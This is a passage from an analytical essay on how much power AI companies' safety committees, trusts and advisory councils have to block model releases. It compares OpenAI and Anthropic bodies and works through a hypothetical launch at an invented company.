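| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | Briefings on current work; no right to test results | Careers outside OpenAI; payment not public | Opposed erotic chats, which OpenAI later shelved under wider pressure |

A body's name is a poor guide to its power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee kept its name as it changed from an advisory body in May 2024 to one with clear power to block releases in October 2025, so a reader has to repeat the test whenever a body's rules change.

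The same committee is harder to classify on internal deployment. The OpenAI Foundation describes it as providing governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which sounds broad enough to cover models that only staff can use. But the clause that lets it halt something mentions only releases. The answer to the third question would therefore be "not public", and the committee's known power to block releases would not count as power to block internal deployment.

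OpenAI's committee and its advisory group both depend on evidence from technical staff, whose organisation is in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, both bodies may get weaker evidence even though nobody has reduced their formal powers.

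It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety and risk committee can stop a release. According to Sharma, the prospectus describes a release process in which the company's Frontier Red Team examines whether each new model could help cyberattackers. Based on the findings, Anthropic may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The committee "helps oversee" safety and security, but Sharma describes no specific role for it in those three decisions. It could have a veto under a charter that outsiders have not seen, or it could learn of the decisions only at its next meeting.

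### How durable the trust's powers are

Sharma confirms that one of the trust's four board seats has additional approval requirements. These requirements do not affect the trust's separate right to refuse some Risk Reports.

The trust agreement also restricts who can sue to enforce its terms. An outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and keep that stake until the case ends. The calculation excludes the trustees' own shares and the founders' special share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for the company. At that valuation, a tenth of all its shares would cost $150 billion. The required stake might cost less because some shares carry no votes, but very few investors could afford it.

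The voting trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement. If the trustees neglected safety, Anthropic and the founders would therefore be best placed to sue them, but theirs are the decisions the trust is supposed to check. Both might have little reason to complain about trustees who approved everything.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the board would normally come up for election each year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust could therefore become much stronger without any change to its purpose or trustees, although nobody knows when.

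### One release, with one fact changed at a time

Orrin Labs, another invented company, plans to release a model at noon on Thursday. At noon on Tuesday, its five-employee safety group objects. The model broke into a simulated bank in 7 of 50 attempts, compared with 1 of 50 for its predecessor, and nobody has tested the new filter that should block requests for such break-ins. The chief executive reads the objection that evening, decides the filter is good enough and overrules the group.

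The board's safety committee receives the file at nine on Wednesday morning, 27 hours before the launch. The committee has four members, none of whom works for Orrin. It can halt a release by a majority vote of the members present, and only the full board can reverse its decision.

The safety group is advisory on this release, because the chief executive could lawfully go ahead over its objection, and she did. The committee has blocking power, because she cannot go ahead if it votes to halt. But the launch will happen unless the committee acts, and it has never halted one.

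One member wants staff to test the filter first, which would take a week. If all four attend, she needs two of the others to vote with her, since a tie lets the launch go ahead. The committee has the power to stop the release, but its members have only a day to read the file, question the testers and decide whether the chief executive was wrong, which may not be enough time.

Each row below changes one fact and leaves everything else as it was.

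| Change | What happens on Thursday | How the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The committee must consent before any release | There is no launch unless the committee votes for it, and a tie or a request for more tests holds it back | The committee has an approval right |
| The committee gets the file only after the launch | The model is on sale before any member knows of the objection | The committee has blocking power on paper but could not use it here |
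| The chief executive can remove members at any time | If she expects them to halt the launch, she can replace them on Wednesday afternoon | The committee is advisory in practice |

If members receive the test results only after a model's release, the committee still has the formal power to halt releases but can no longer stop this one. Members would then need the power to withdraw the model, which is a different decision and requires a new set of answers. A company that describes its committee's veto should therefore also publish when members receive the test results.

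If the chief executive can remove committee members before they vote, she can override the committee by preventing a decision to halt the launch, which she could not lawfully ignore. If removal took 30 days, the committee could still stop Thursday's launch, and her power would affect only its durability, by letting her weaken it before the next launch.

As another safeguard, Sharma suggests requiring anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. At Orrin, the committee would then get the chief executive's reasoning along with the objection. This might help members question her, but it would give them no more time or votes, so the committee's classification would stay the same.

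### Where the different views would reject the test

People who equate oversight with the power to stop a release would accept the first four questions and might ignore the rest, because they think durability and independence affect how well a body oversees, not whether it does. They would also object to putting appointment power in its own class, since trustees who can replace a director next month can't stop a launch this week. The order of the questions partly reflects this view, because independence and information can't supply a missing power. But the later questions still matter, because a committee that hears of a launch too late can't stop it, as the Orrin example shows.

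Anyone who thinks the power to appoint directors matters most would rightly object that the opening question judges one decision at a time. This can miss how appointments influence every decision, because executives may never propose a launch that they expect the directors to reject. The test may therefore lead a reader to underrate Anthropic's trust.

Auditors would move the sixth question to the top. They would not call a committee's work oversight if it voted on misleading test results, yet this classification test could still credit the committee with an approval right. They would also want to know who checked the file before the members received it. A reader can add that to the sixth question, but moving the question to the top would create a different problem, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees detailed evidence and still cannot prevent a launch.

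The "advisory" category includes both a council that helped design parental controls and one that never met, which is a good reason to report what each body has done. Defenders of advisory councils could complain that the category is too broad, but its breadth does not justify a stronger classification.

People who trust only law and outsiders object that all five bodies belong to the companies or were set up by them, so the test compares only the wrong kind of body. They would give most weight to whether someone outside could enforce each power. OpenAI's committee does better than the others on that question, because California's Attorney General can go to court over the memorandum.

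The test also works for people and organizations outside the company. METR's team at Anthropic can publish its findings, but Anthropic can release a model whatever METR finds, so METR has no blocking power. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, and the company could not overrule the decision. The Secretary would therefore have blocking power if Congress passed the bill.

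Sharma offers a shorter test for company boards. He asks who can pause a launch, whether the company can afford the delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. The eight questions already cover the first point but not the second, which could matter a great deal when a delay upsets customers and investors. A reader could add penalties to the question about durability, since a rule that managers can break freely may not last.

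Before the board approves a launch, Sharma would have the chief financial officer work out the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on computing bills, obligations to customers and staff pay. He presents 90 days as a stress test, not a standard length for a pause.

Outsiders can do a rough version of this calculation for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. Spread evenly over seven years, those commitments would come to about $28 billion every 90 days. Anthropic could pay that even if it earned nothing, and delaying one model would not stop customers from paying for the others. The calculation ignores other costs and assumes a payment schedule that may be wrong, but it suggests that a missed revenue target or a falling share price would put more pressure on Anthropic's directors than a shortage of cash.
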